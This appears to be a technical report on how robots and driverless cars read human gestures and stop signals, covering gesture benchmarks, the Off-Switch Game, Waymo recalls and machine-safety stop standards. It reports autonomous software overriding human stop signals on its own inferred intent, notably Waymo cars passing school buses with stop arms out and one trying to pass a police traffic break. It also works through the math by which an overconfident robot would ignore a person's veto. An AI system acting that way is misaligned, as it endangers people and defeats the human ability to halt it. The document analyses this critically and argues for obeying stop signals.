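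### Do newer models do better at pointing?

*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer VLMs on images showing the view of the person pointing, as smart glasses would record it. The questions were about what an object was, what it was for or what was written on it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.3% and GPT-5.2 Instant 59.3%, while people scored 95.9%. On real photographs alone, the two models scored 72.0% and 66.8%.

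The most common mistakes were choosing something right next to the finger, or ignoring the hand and choosing whatever stood out. In one photograph, a person points at a white jacket, but the finger appears closer to a brown one, and the untrained models chose wrongly. Saying "the object I am pointing at" instead of "this" didn't reliably help, so the models seem to have trouble with following the line of the finger, not with understanding the request.

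*Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from video. When someone pointed at two black pots, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B described the pots as having different colours. To fix this, the researchers give the model the 3D positions of the hand's joints.

Training helps too. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-32B on computer-generated pictures of pointing hands, and its overall score rose from 60.5% to 78.3%. On real photographs it rose less, from 64.3% to 71.8%. *Beyond Language* (2026) reports that its best method drew a box that overlapped well with the right object in 64% of cases. In these tests, pointing is still hard for general models from late 2025, but a robot usually watches from in front or from the side, where the geometry is different.

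### The right gesture but the wrong response

A robot that names a gesture correctly may still do the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues designed *SafeGesture*, published in August 2026, to test separately whether a robot can name a gesture and whether it can choose the right response. They took 100 photographs each of an open palm, a fist, a pointing finger, a thumbs up, a finger held to the lips, and a thumb and little finger held out like a telephone. They paired every photograph with eight written descriptions, seven giving a setting (a construction site with a crane, a factory robot, a busy road, a pedestrian crossing, a hospital ward, a care home and a living room) and one giving no information about the place, for a total of 4,800 items.

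For each item, a model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses:

- halt immediately
- slow down, alert someone or watch more closely
- get help
- do nothing special
- verify, because the evidence isn't sufficient

| Model or rule | Named the gesture | Chose the right response | Times it chose "verify" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 53.3% | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.9% | 39.5% | 16 |
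| InternVL2-8B | 64.2% | 46.8% | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 50.5% | 32.4% | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 45.8% | 32.9% | 0 |
| Most common answer for each setting, ignoring the image | – | 58.3% | 600 |

"Verify" was the right answer for 1,200 items, and only GPT-4o chose it about that often. Qwen named the finger on the lips in 97.8% of the photographs but chose the right response in only 1.0%, because it nearly always answered "verify".

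The models also erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o recognised the gesture but failed to act when it should have in 20.4% of all items, and acted needlessly in 2.9%. For Qwen, the figures were 1.9% and 33.1%. If they controlled a robot arm, GPT-4o would tend to keep moving when it should stop, and Qwen would tend to stop when it didn't need to.

Recognizing gestures more accurately wouldn't fix this. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o in words which gesture the person was making, it chose the right response for only 27 of the 48 combinations of gesture and setting, compared with 28 for the rule that ignores the image.

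That rule's higher accuracy mainly shows that accuracy is a poor way to choose a safety system. The rule never chooses "halt", so it would leave a robot arm running whatever gesture a worker made, whereas GPT-4o chose "halt" for 78.2% of the items that required it. On a measure that gives all five responses equal weight, GPT-4o scored 52.6 and the rule 37.3. The rule also had an advantage, because the researchers built it from the test's own answers, which the models never saw.

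The test has other limits. Its right answers are a small group's consensus, and the researchers didn't measure how often other people would agree. All 100 photographs of a gesture share one answer in each setting, so there are only 48 independent decisions. The margin of error is therefore wide, from 40.3% to 66.1% for GPT-4o's responses, and GPT-4o may have scored below the rule by chance. The photographs also don't show movement. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may reason better about the settings. A factory could also give a model the factory's own rules, which the researchers didn't try.

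### Gestures in traffic

Driverless cars have to understand people who direct traffic, whether police officers or bystanders. For *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) filmed one actor making gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow" in eight short videos. They gave three open vision-language models eight frames at a time.

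The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only when a model finds every example of a gesture and gives no false alarms. Descriptions written by licensed drivers scored 0.70. One model answered "stop" 56 times out of 62, so it would have scored very well on a test with only stop signals. Another often mistook "reverse" for "stop", an understandable mistake because the actor pushed his flat palms towards the camera, and one of the drivers also thought he might mean "stop" or "slow down". Eight frames last about a quarter of a second, too short to show some gestures in full.

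The study is small, with one actor standing a metre or two from the camera against a white wall. Gestures would probably be harder to read on a real street. The researchers also showed ChatGPT-4o a picture of a girl walking past a car with her arms at her sides, and it said that she was raising one arm to wave or point. A car that made this mistake could stop for no reason, or set off as if somebody had waved it on. A follow-up, *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026), concludes that vision alone isn't yet reliable enough for traffic gestures, and suggests that cars also listen for sounds such as whistles.

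### Free gestures and fixed codes

Agreeing on signals in advance can reduce ambiguity. Crane crews do this because the operator often can't see the load or hear the people near it. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Signals—general requirements* (2012) specifies a "Standard Method" for hand signals. Crane Hot Line's *Signalperson Training* (2025) says there are about 20 standard signals and that the crew must agree on any special ones before the lift.

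The rules also specify who may give a signal and whom it is for, which a camera can't easily work out. According to J. J. Keller's *Signals general requirements*, only one person at a time may direct a crane, but anyone who notices a danger must give the stop signal, and the operator must obey it. When someone directs several cranes, each signal must make clear which crane it is for. A factory could copy these rules for robots, whatever recognition software it uses.

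A fixed code works only if people remember it. In Heavy Equipment Colleges of America's *Mobile Crane Signals* (2020), the signal for "stop" is one arm held out to the side, palm down, swinging back and forth. The emergency stop is the same motion with both arms. Neither signal includes a raised palm, but a frightened visitor would probably raise one. In Kim and colleagues' answer key, a machine should halt for a raised palm near a crane, but a robot that recognized only the official signals could miss it.

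Signals in a code should also look different from one another. *MoRSE* (2022), a system for rescue workers, uses arm signals from airport ground crews because they differ clearly in timing and movement. *FR-GESTURE* has some pairs that look more alike. Raised hands mean "I need help", but raised hands with the palms crossed above the head mean the operation is over and the robot should go back to base. From seven metres away in smoke, a robot might confuse the two and leave someone who needs help.

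People need no training to use free gestures, which can express things that no fixed set of signals includes. In *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models* (2023), a person moves a closed fist up and down and says "I am looking for a tool", and the robot hands over a hammer rather than a screwdriver. Free gestures suit requests where a mistake would do little harm. For commands that move or halt heavy machinery, a small, fixed set of signals is safer, as long as the robot reacts cautiously to gestures outside that set.

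### Different cultures and different bodies

*On the Design of Human-Robot Collaboration Gestures* (2024) describes the thumbs up as having the same meaning across cultures. In *Mind the Gesture* (2025), Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues list it, the open palm and the pointing finger among 25 gestures that can offend people in some countries. They asked annotators from 18 world regions about the gestures, then tested AI models on the answers. The models often interpreted gestures by their US meanings, and GPT-4o did so in 82.8% of the relevant cases. The study measured offence rather than obedience to commands, but a robot with the same bias could misread workers from outside the United States. A site code helps because everyone learns the same meaning for each gesture.

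Physical differences also affect how people gesture. The crane signals require a person to stretch out one arm, or both for an emergency stop, which someone with a shoulder injury may not be able to do. A tremor can make a steady palm look like a wave, and a hand with missing fingers may not match any in the training data. *FR-GESTURE* accepts its "freeze" signal from either hand, which helps a firefighter who is holding a hose.

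These systems are mostly tested on small groups of young people. In *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction*, Islam, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) recorded 66 people pointing at and describing objects for a robot, both in a laboratory and elsewhere. That is a large group for this field, but most were students and their average age was 27. *GIVE* compared a person from its training data with two strangers who had different builds and clothes. Its original policy chose the right object in four of ten attempts for the familiar person, one of ten for the first stranger and none for the second. With the skeleton, ray and description, it chose correctly eight times for the familiar person, and eight and six times for the strangers. Drawing a skeleton seems to make the robot less dependent on what a person looks like, but a test with two strangers doesn't show how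 it would cope with an older worker whose hands shake.

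## When may a robot put its own reading of intent above a signal?

A robot that recognises a stop signal still has to decide whether to obey it. For example, an arm may be a second away from pressing a part into its fixture when the worker beside it raises her palm. Everything in the arm's model of the task suggests that she wants the part pressed in. She may be signalling to somebody else, or she may have misjudged what the arm is about to do. If the robot relies on its model over her signal, it will finish the job instead of stopping.

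*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot gains by leaving that choice to the person. The paper is mainly about future machines that might resist shutdown, but its model is simple enough to apply to a robot arm.

### What a person's veto is worth

The game has two players, a person and a robot that tries to do what is best for her. The robot has an action in mind but doesn't know how much she would value it. Call that value U. It is positive if she wants the action and negative if she doesn't. The robot can:

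- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that she can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0)

A person who always judges correctly will allow the action when U is positive and halt the robot when U is negative. Waiting for her decision, or *deferring*, is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. Suppose the arm gives a 60% chance that pressing the part in is worth +10 to the worker, and a 40% chance that it is worth −20 because her finger is in the fixture. Then:

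- acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching off is worth 0
- deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot gets the benefit of the action when she wants it and avoids the harm when she doesn't.

This works only because her decision depends on U. A power cut also halts a robot, but power cuts are no more likely when the action is harmful, so the robot learns nothing about the action from one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot gains nothing by deferring to a person if it models her the same way, as a random part of its surroundings. They also note that a robot could know a person's preferences exactly and still lack a fact that she has. That may be the best reason for a factory robot to obey a raised palm,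 since the worker may have seen a cracked part or a trapped sleeve that the robot's cameras missed.

### How false confidence removes the reason to stop

People make mistakes, and the more confident the robot is, the more those mistakes count against deferring. Suppose the arm now gives a 95% chance to +10 and only 5% to −20. Acting at once is worth 8.5. If the worker makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

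0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.05 × (−20) × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This drops below 8.5 once e passes about 9.5%. So a robot that is 95% sure would do better, by its own calculation, to ignore a worker who is wrong one time in ten. The same sum for other levels of confidence gives:

| Robot's belief that she wants the action | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
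|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the first row, acting has a negative value, so the robot's alternative to deferring is to switch itself off. The last row matches Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' general proof that a robot certain of what a person wants has a reason to defer only if that person never makes a mistake.

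A robot is sometimes justified in trusting its own reading of intent over a signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has the correct destination and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so putting a big red off switch in front of the child would be irresponsible.

But the robot can calculate only with its own estimate. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to its reading of intent when the evidence supports 60%, and the worker errs 10% of the time. It calculates 8.5 for acting and 8.45 for deferring, so it acts. At 60%, the values are −2 for acting and 4.6 for deferring, so it should have deferred. A Bayesian robot whose list of possible goals omits the true one can easily become this overconfident, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

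Errors in recognising gestures add to the worker's own errors. If the worker is wrong 5% of the time and the camera software misreads her 5% of the time, the decision that reaches the robot is wrong 9.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the limit for a robot that is 95% sure. The robot cannot tell whether the worker misjudged or the software misread her gesture.

A mistaken stop also does more harm in the game than it usually does in practice. Switching the robot off in the game loses the whole +10, while a factory worker can restart the arm and lose a few seconds. If a mistaken stop loses 1 instead of 10, deferring is worth 9.5 − 1.95e to the robot that is 95% sure, where e is the worker's error rate, and it beats acting unless the worker is wrong more than half the time. That is a strong argument for obeying stop signals even from people who often give them needlessly, as long as the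 robot can stop safely.

A robot can treat a raised palm as a veto, but it shouldn't treat the lack of one as permission. In the game, the robot announces its action and the person either allows it or doesn't. A real robot arm is already moving, and a worker who doesn't raise her palm may be looking the other way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve and a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions as usually unrealistic and finds that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who don't see everything. This is closer to the case of the worker and the arm, since she may not know what the arm will do next and the arm may not detect where her other hand is.

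Even with better modelling, a robot that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it watches people and becomes more certain. After a year beside the same worker, the arm's model might indicate that her raised palm provides little new information. If the model is wrong, that year will have made the robot more confident without correcting the error.

### The case against pure obedience

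In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that blind obedience limits how much a robot can help. In their model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The robot doesn't know her preferences but learns about them from her orders. Because people sometimes give the wrong order, a robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders.

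Suppose a worker has told a robot forty times to put steel screws in the left bin, and now she tells it to put one in the right bin. An obedient robot puts the screw in the right bin. A robot that infers her preferences from all forty-one orders may decide that she misspoke and put it in the left. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, the best preference-inferring robot does at least as well as the obedient one at every step, and obedience is the best policy only if the person never errs.

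They also ran simulations in which a robot chose among ten actions, each with ten features that the person might care about. As the robot learned, it gained more value than an obedient robot and followed fewer orders. In the end it obeyed only when the person ordered the best action. The robot could gain more when the person was less rational, but it took longer to learn what she wanted because her orders were less reliable evidence.

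If the left bin is full but the robot's model has no notion of a full bin, no amount of learning will lead the robot to the right answer, and it will correct an order that needed no correcting. Milli and colleagues tested this kind of mistake and found that a robot whose model lacked something the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better than a blindly obedient one. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore probably include too many rather than too few.

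A feature missing from a robot's model can leave it unable to recognize that a person wants it to stop. In a case adapted from one of their examples, an arm's model describes each action only by its speed, with −1 for backing up, 0 for halting and +1 for going on. The robot assumes an action's value is its speed times an unknown weight. A positive weight makes going on best and a negative weight makes backing up best, but no weight makes halting better than both. The robot would therefore treat every "stop" as an error, however often the worker repeated it. Adding a second feature, such as the risk of pinching a hand while moving, would let the robot infer that the worker may want it to halt.

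Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect gaps in its model of a person's preferences. One standard method infers the preferences that make the person's orders so far most probable. A robot using this method should almost always follow the first order, because it has no earlier evidence against that order. If its model favours disobeying even then, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should fall back on obedience. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err towards obedience for now.

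Other researchers have started to test refusal directly, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for "ethical disobedience". But the proof by Milli and colleagues treats all orders alike, and for robots near people the kind of order matters. Disobeying "go" usually wastes some time, but disobeying "stop" may crush a hand. Their own examples fit this distinction, since they say a car driving too fast in snow should let its owner take over but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The owner wants to make the car's driving less dangerous, whereas the child would take control of a moving car without being able to drive.

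### The school buses that Waymo's cars drove past

A recall at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, shows what can happen when inferred intent overrides a stop signal. In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars often recognised the signal and stopped, but some then drove on while the arm was still out.

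The company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the report, the cars already had software to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. That software had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and should move.

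In the terms of the off-switch game, the car acted on its guess about what the bus driver wanted, although the bus's stop arm already showed this. As a rough calculation, suppose that moving out of the way is worth 1 when the bus really is blocked, and that driving on does an expected harm of 1,000 when children may be crossing. The car should then move only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the bus is blocked. Even then, waiting would be better, because the driver can retract the arm in a second.

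Waymo took eight weeks from the first known case to a complete fix:

- Mid-September 2025: Waymo deploys the new software widely.
- 22 September: In the first known case, a car slows to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drives on before the arm retracts.
- October: Engineers find the cause while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses.
- 30 October: The company decides on an urgent software update.
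- 5–17 November: The update reaches all affected cars.
- 2 December: Waymo's safety board decides to file a recall, which it submits on 10 December.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but was a formality, because all of them already had the updated software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It said the cars' sensors for detecting people and avoiding crashes kept working as they passed the buses. With the update, the cars no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying still for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

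The citations don't cover every case. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 times that school year when a Waymo car passed one of its buses. Five of these came after the company had assured the district that it had updated the software. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's letter, which dates that assurance to 5 November and describes a car passing a bus while a student was still in the road. The update didn't reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved old software. Some of the cars may also have passed for other reasons. NHTSA had opened an investigation after a media report of a car approaching a stopped bus from a side street and driving across in front of it.

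It is still unclear whether the fix worked. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). The regulator said most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. The fix may still have helped, because the period after it is almost a year and the period before it was only about two months. The rate per school day or per bus encounter would be a better measure. But even a lower rate would be a problem for Waymo, because a car has to stop for every school bus.

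The fix may have removed one cause and left others. It changed which of two goals came first, so it couldn't help a car that failed to see the arm or one that approached from an angle where the software didn't treat the bus as relevant. The statistics from an earlier stage of the investigation would be the same whether the cars were misreading the bus or its driver's intent.

### Officers and patrol cars

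In November 2026 Waymo filed another recall, this time over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on NHTSA's notice, a car might stop for an officer's hand signal and then fail to stay stopped. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with software older than an update of 17 September 2026. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the same number and says it appears to be the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report of 3,871 vehicles, which may be an older count of a fast-growing fleet.

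The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

The reports don't explain how the software went wrong, but a car could lose a stop signal when something blocks its view of the person giving it. Suppose the software gives a 95% probability that an officer is holding the car back, and then a van pulls in front of her. The software assumes that an officer who is still there will be missing from 30% of camera frames, and that one who has left will be missing from all of them. One frame without her lowers the probability to 85%, a second lowers it to 63% and a third to 34%. At ten frames a second, the car would discard the signal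 in less than a third of a second.

The mistake is to count each frame as fresh evidence when the same van hides her in all of them. If the software accounts for the van blocking its view, she is equally likely to be missing from the picture whether she is there or not, so the probability should stay at 95%. A simpler safeguard is to make the stop last until somebody ends it. A driver stopped by an officer likewise stays put when she lowers her palm or a van passes between them.

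On the day Waymo finished that update, one of its cars encountered a stop signal that didn't involve a gesture. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris, a procedure called a *traffic break*. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan explains that patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. He had never heard of traffic breaks when he first came upon one while driving, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

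Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that the Waymo car tried to get past the patrol cars. It edged towards a gap beside them and hesitated, then went back into line after officers drove into the gap to close it. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident. No one was hurt, but the debris crew was relying on the road being closed.

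By mid-November, California had barred Waymo from its freeways, mainly because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on a separate recall over closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers an earlier construction-zone recall, says some cars entered the zones because the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. As in the school bus cases, the software put a sensible goal ahead of a closure or a stop signal.

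### Waymo's record and the price of stopping

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the company said in June 2026 its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a driver and had 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the 2025 recall. When Waymo's engineers found the fault, they could correct every car within weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

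These are good reasons to want the cars on the road, but they don't show whether the cars obey signals. Crash statistics leave out most missed stops because most don't end in a collision. A driver who illegally passes fifty stopped school buses without hitting anybody has a perfect crash record. Shared software also carries a risk, since one change to the prediction method gave thousands of cars the same fault at once. Bad habits spread more slowly among human drivers, but they are much harder to correct.

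Stopping too readily can also cause harm, so Waymo had a reason to teach its cars not to block buses. In a video posted in May 2026, a woman sat behind two Waymo cars that stayed still through ten green lights. Wilson's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that she called the emergency services after 50 minutes. In Wuhan in April 2026, a malfunction stopped more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis in traffic, according to TNW (2026). The OECD's incident summary, *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), mentions sudden braking that injured test drivers and safety operators, and cars that obstructed emergency services.

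None of these halts began with a person signalling stop, so they aren't an argument for ignoring people who do. They show what a false stop can cost on a busy street. A robot can compare the two kinds of error with a simple rule. If a missed stop costs M and a false stop costs F, it should halt when the probability that somebody wants it to stop is greater than

F / (F + M)

For an arm where a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false one, the threshold for halting is about a 0.1% chance that the signal is meant for it. For a car in fast traffic, where a missed stop is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. Both are far below 50%, so even the car should halt for many signals it judges are probably not meant for it. The arm would halt for almost any raised hand, and factories might have to design the workspace so that workers' hands seldom come into view.

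### Who has the authority to signal?

Hogan asks what a driverless car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A human driver looks at the uniform, the patrol car parked nearby and the dead traffic light, and usually judges correctly. A camera can record the same things, but none of them proves authority. Anybody can buy a reflective vest, and a real officer may be off duty or in plain clothes.

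On a crane crew, one person directs but anybody may signal stop. The same rule would suit most robots, because a false stop signal usually only delays the robot, while a false go signal can send a car into cross traffic. A robot can therefore obey a stop signal from someone it knows very little about, but it needs to know a lot about a person before it obeys a go signal.

But false stop signals can do harm. A prankster could hold up a driverless taxi all evening, and a robber could raise a palm to trap the passenger. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to stop at once for anybody but require more evidence the longer it stays stopped. If a taxi is still waiting after half a minute, it might have a remote employee look at the camera images. A factory robot could ask a supervisor to check.

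The toddler in the driverless car seems to be an exception to the rule that anybody may stop a robot, because her switch would leave her alone in a stationary car on a public road, and she couldn't judge whether that was safe. If a child stands in front of the car with her hand up, the car should stop whether or not she has any authority. The effect of the stop is what matters in these cases, and some stops are dangerous, such as one on a railway crossing.

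People with equal authority may also contradict each other. At a large junction, one officer may wave a car forward while another holds up a palm. Since the car can recover from a needless wait, it should obey the raised palm unless it is standing somewhere dangerous. Sometimes the person an officer waves at can't control the car. The patrol officers on Interstate 280 had no way to talk to whoever was responsible for the Waymo car, so they used their bumpers to direct it. A direct line from officers to the company's remote staff would help, although the company would have to check that the caller was really an officer.

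### Read "stop" literally and "go" cautiously

These arguments suggest a rule of thumb. A robot should take a stop signal at face value, without asking whether the person really means it, and should treat a go signal as permission that it still has to check. The rule follows from the difference in cost, and it leaves room for the kind of judgement that Milli and colleagues want, because a robot may still refuse to move when someone tells it to. It does well on some of the cases and less well on others:

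| Case | What the rule requires | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with its arm out | Stay stopped until the arm retracts | Well; it would have prevented the 2025 fault |
| Officer hidden by a van | Stay stopped until somebody signals go | Well, but the car is stuck if the officer has left |
| Patrol cars weaving across the road | Stay behind them | Only if the car recognises the weaving as a stop signal |
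| Officer waving the car through a red light | Check the officer and the junction, then go slowly | Safe, but it may hold up traffic |
| Worker reaching for a shelf with an open hand | Nothing, because she isn't signalling | The robot may halt anyway if it takes the hand for a palm |
| Passenger facing a robber with a raised palm | Stop | Badly |

The school-bus case also shows that the rule needs more precise wording. The software inferred from the positions and predicted movements of other vehicles that the cars should go, though nobody had told them to, so a cue cancelled a signal. A robot should end a stop only when someone entitled to do so signals it to move, however strongly the cues suggest that the person would like it to move. If the worker lowers her palm and turns back to the bench, the arm should stay where it is until she tells it to start.

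A robot that takes signals literally still has to decide whether the worker's raised hand is a stop signal, even though it no longer has to judge whether she is right to want a stop. On Interstate 280, a car with a literal rule would have failed in the same way if its software had detected only some slow vehicles and a gap. The threshold F / (F + M) helps because a car that was only 10% sure the weaving patrol cars were signaling it to stay back would already have enough reason to do so.

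The hidden officer is the hardest case because, under the rule, the car can't leave even if she has finished her shift. A timer that releases the car after a minute would only delay the fault that led to Waymo's recall. The car could edge forward for a better view, but a crossing pedestrian might not expect that from a car that an officer has stopped. It would be safer for the car to stay put and call a remote employee, who can check whether anybody is still directing traffic at the junction. If somebody answers, the drivers behind would wait a minute or two.

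## What has to happen when someone says stop?

A robot told to stop has to bring its moving weight to rest without hurting anyone. If the worker shouts "stop" while the arm is carrying a part towards the fixture, the arm could cut the power to its motors at once, brake first and then cut the power, or brake and keep the power on. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines these as stop categories 0, 1 and 2.

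| Category | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts motor power at once; mechanical brakes clamp the joints | The arm may leave its path or drop its load |
| 1 | Brakes with its motors, then cuts the power | The motors and their electronics must keep working a moment longer |
| 2 | Brakes with its motors and keeps the power on | A later fault could set the arm moving again |

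An emergency stop may use only category 0 or category 1, both of which appear in iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the International Organization for Standardization's emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850. The designer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks. Category 2 doesn't qualify because it leaves the motors powered. Someone who presses the stop button may have just seen the arm do something its programmers never intended, and with the power still on, the same fault could move the arm again while she is reaching in to free a part.

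Category 0 has its own dangers, even though it sounds like the safest choice. Mechanical brakes can slow an arm but can't steer it. If the arm has already pinned the worker's hand against the fixture, the brakes will hold it there. ISO (2015) therefore requires that an emergency stop not interfere with freeing a trapped person, and people can release the brakes on many arms by hand.

### Why a stop has to hold

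After an emergency stop, the machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it by hand. The reset must only allow the machine to be started again, not start it. Schneider Electric, which makes safety controllers, warns in *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* that a machine may need a separate start command after the reset.

Suppose the worker presses the button and puts both hands into the fixture to free a jammed part. A colleague on the other side of the machine finds the button pressed, assumes the problem is over and twists it back out. If releasing the button restarted the arm, the arm would crush her hands. If restarting requires a separate command, the colleague also has to go to the control panel, which the factory can place where he can see the fixture.

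### Emergency stops and protective stops

The safety controller triggers a protective stop whenever somebody comes too close, which may happen dozens of times in a shift. A manual reset each time would make the robot almost useless. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, therefore allows a category 2 protective stop, in which the joints stay powered and the robot keeps its place in the program. The safety controller monitors the joints and cuts the power if any of them moves.

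The arm may restart by itself once the worker has left, provided the sensors can detect her anywhere in the danger area. If she could be standing behind the fixture, where no sensor reaches, somebody has to look there before resetting the arm.

An emergency stop is for cases that the sensors and guards don't cover. A person must be able to trigger it with a single action, and it must work at all times and override every other function of the machine. ISO treats it as an addition to other protective measures, so installing one doesn't by itself make a dangerous arm acceptable. ISO (2015) exempts machines where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

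A shout or a raised palm triggers neither kind of stop, because only the robot's ordinary software receives it.

### How close may she come?

A protective stop helps only if it begins early enough. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, gives a formula for the smallest safe distance between a person and a moving robot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took over this material. The formula adds up six distances:

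S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the arm is moving straight towards the worker at 1 metre per second. Its sensors and controller need 0.1 seconds to react, and braking then takes 0.3 seconds. She is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed used in the formula if the system doesn't measure how fast people are moving. The last column shows what happens if the stop begins half a second later because software first has to recognise a word or gesture.

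| Term | Meaning | Sensor triggers the stop | Half a second later |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far she walks before the arm is still | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 m |
| S_r | How far the arm travels before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 m |
| S_s | How far it travels while braking | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | How far she can reach in before the sensor notices | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
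| Z_d | Possible error in her measured position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Possible error in the arm's position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| S | Smallest safe distance | 1.20 m | 2.50 m |

The reaction time, braking time and last three distances are made up for the example, and real values vary a lot. A scanner near the floor detects her legs but not her outstretched arm, so C might be 0.85 metres instead of 0.20. The safe distance would then be 1.85 metres.

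The arm can shorten the distance it needs by slowing down. At 0.25 metres per second, with equally hard braking, it needs only about 0.62 metres. Many robots therefore slow down when someone approaches and stop only if the person keeps coming.

### What half a second costs

In the half-second the software takes to recognise the signal, the arm travels another 0.5 metres and the worker another 0.8, so they end up 1.3 metres closer together. That half-second doesn't include the time she takes to notice the danger and say the word. If she is standing still when she shouts, the gap shrinks by only the arm's 0.5 metres. But the safety distance also has to be long enough to protect a colleague who is walking past and hasn't noticed anything.

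Slowing the robot down can't make up for the delay if the factory has only the original 1.20 metres to spare. A walking person covers 0.96 metres in the 0.6 seconds before braking starts, and the three allowances for reach and measurement add another 0.31. The total is 1.27 metres, so even a very slow arm would break the rule. A robot in that space needs a sensor that detects people directly, however good its speech recognition is.

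### When the robot touches her anyway

The last layer of protection limits how hard the robot can hit or squeeze someone, even if it has misunderstood them or failed to detect them before contact. Designers limit the robot's speed, moving weight and motor force, round off its edges, and have the safety controller stop it when it meets unexpected resistance.

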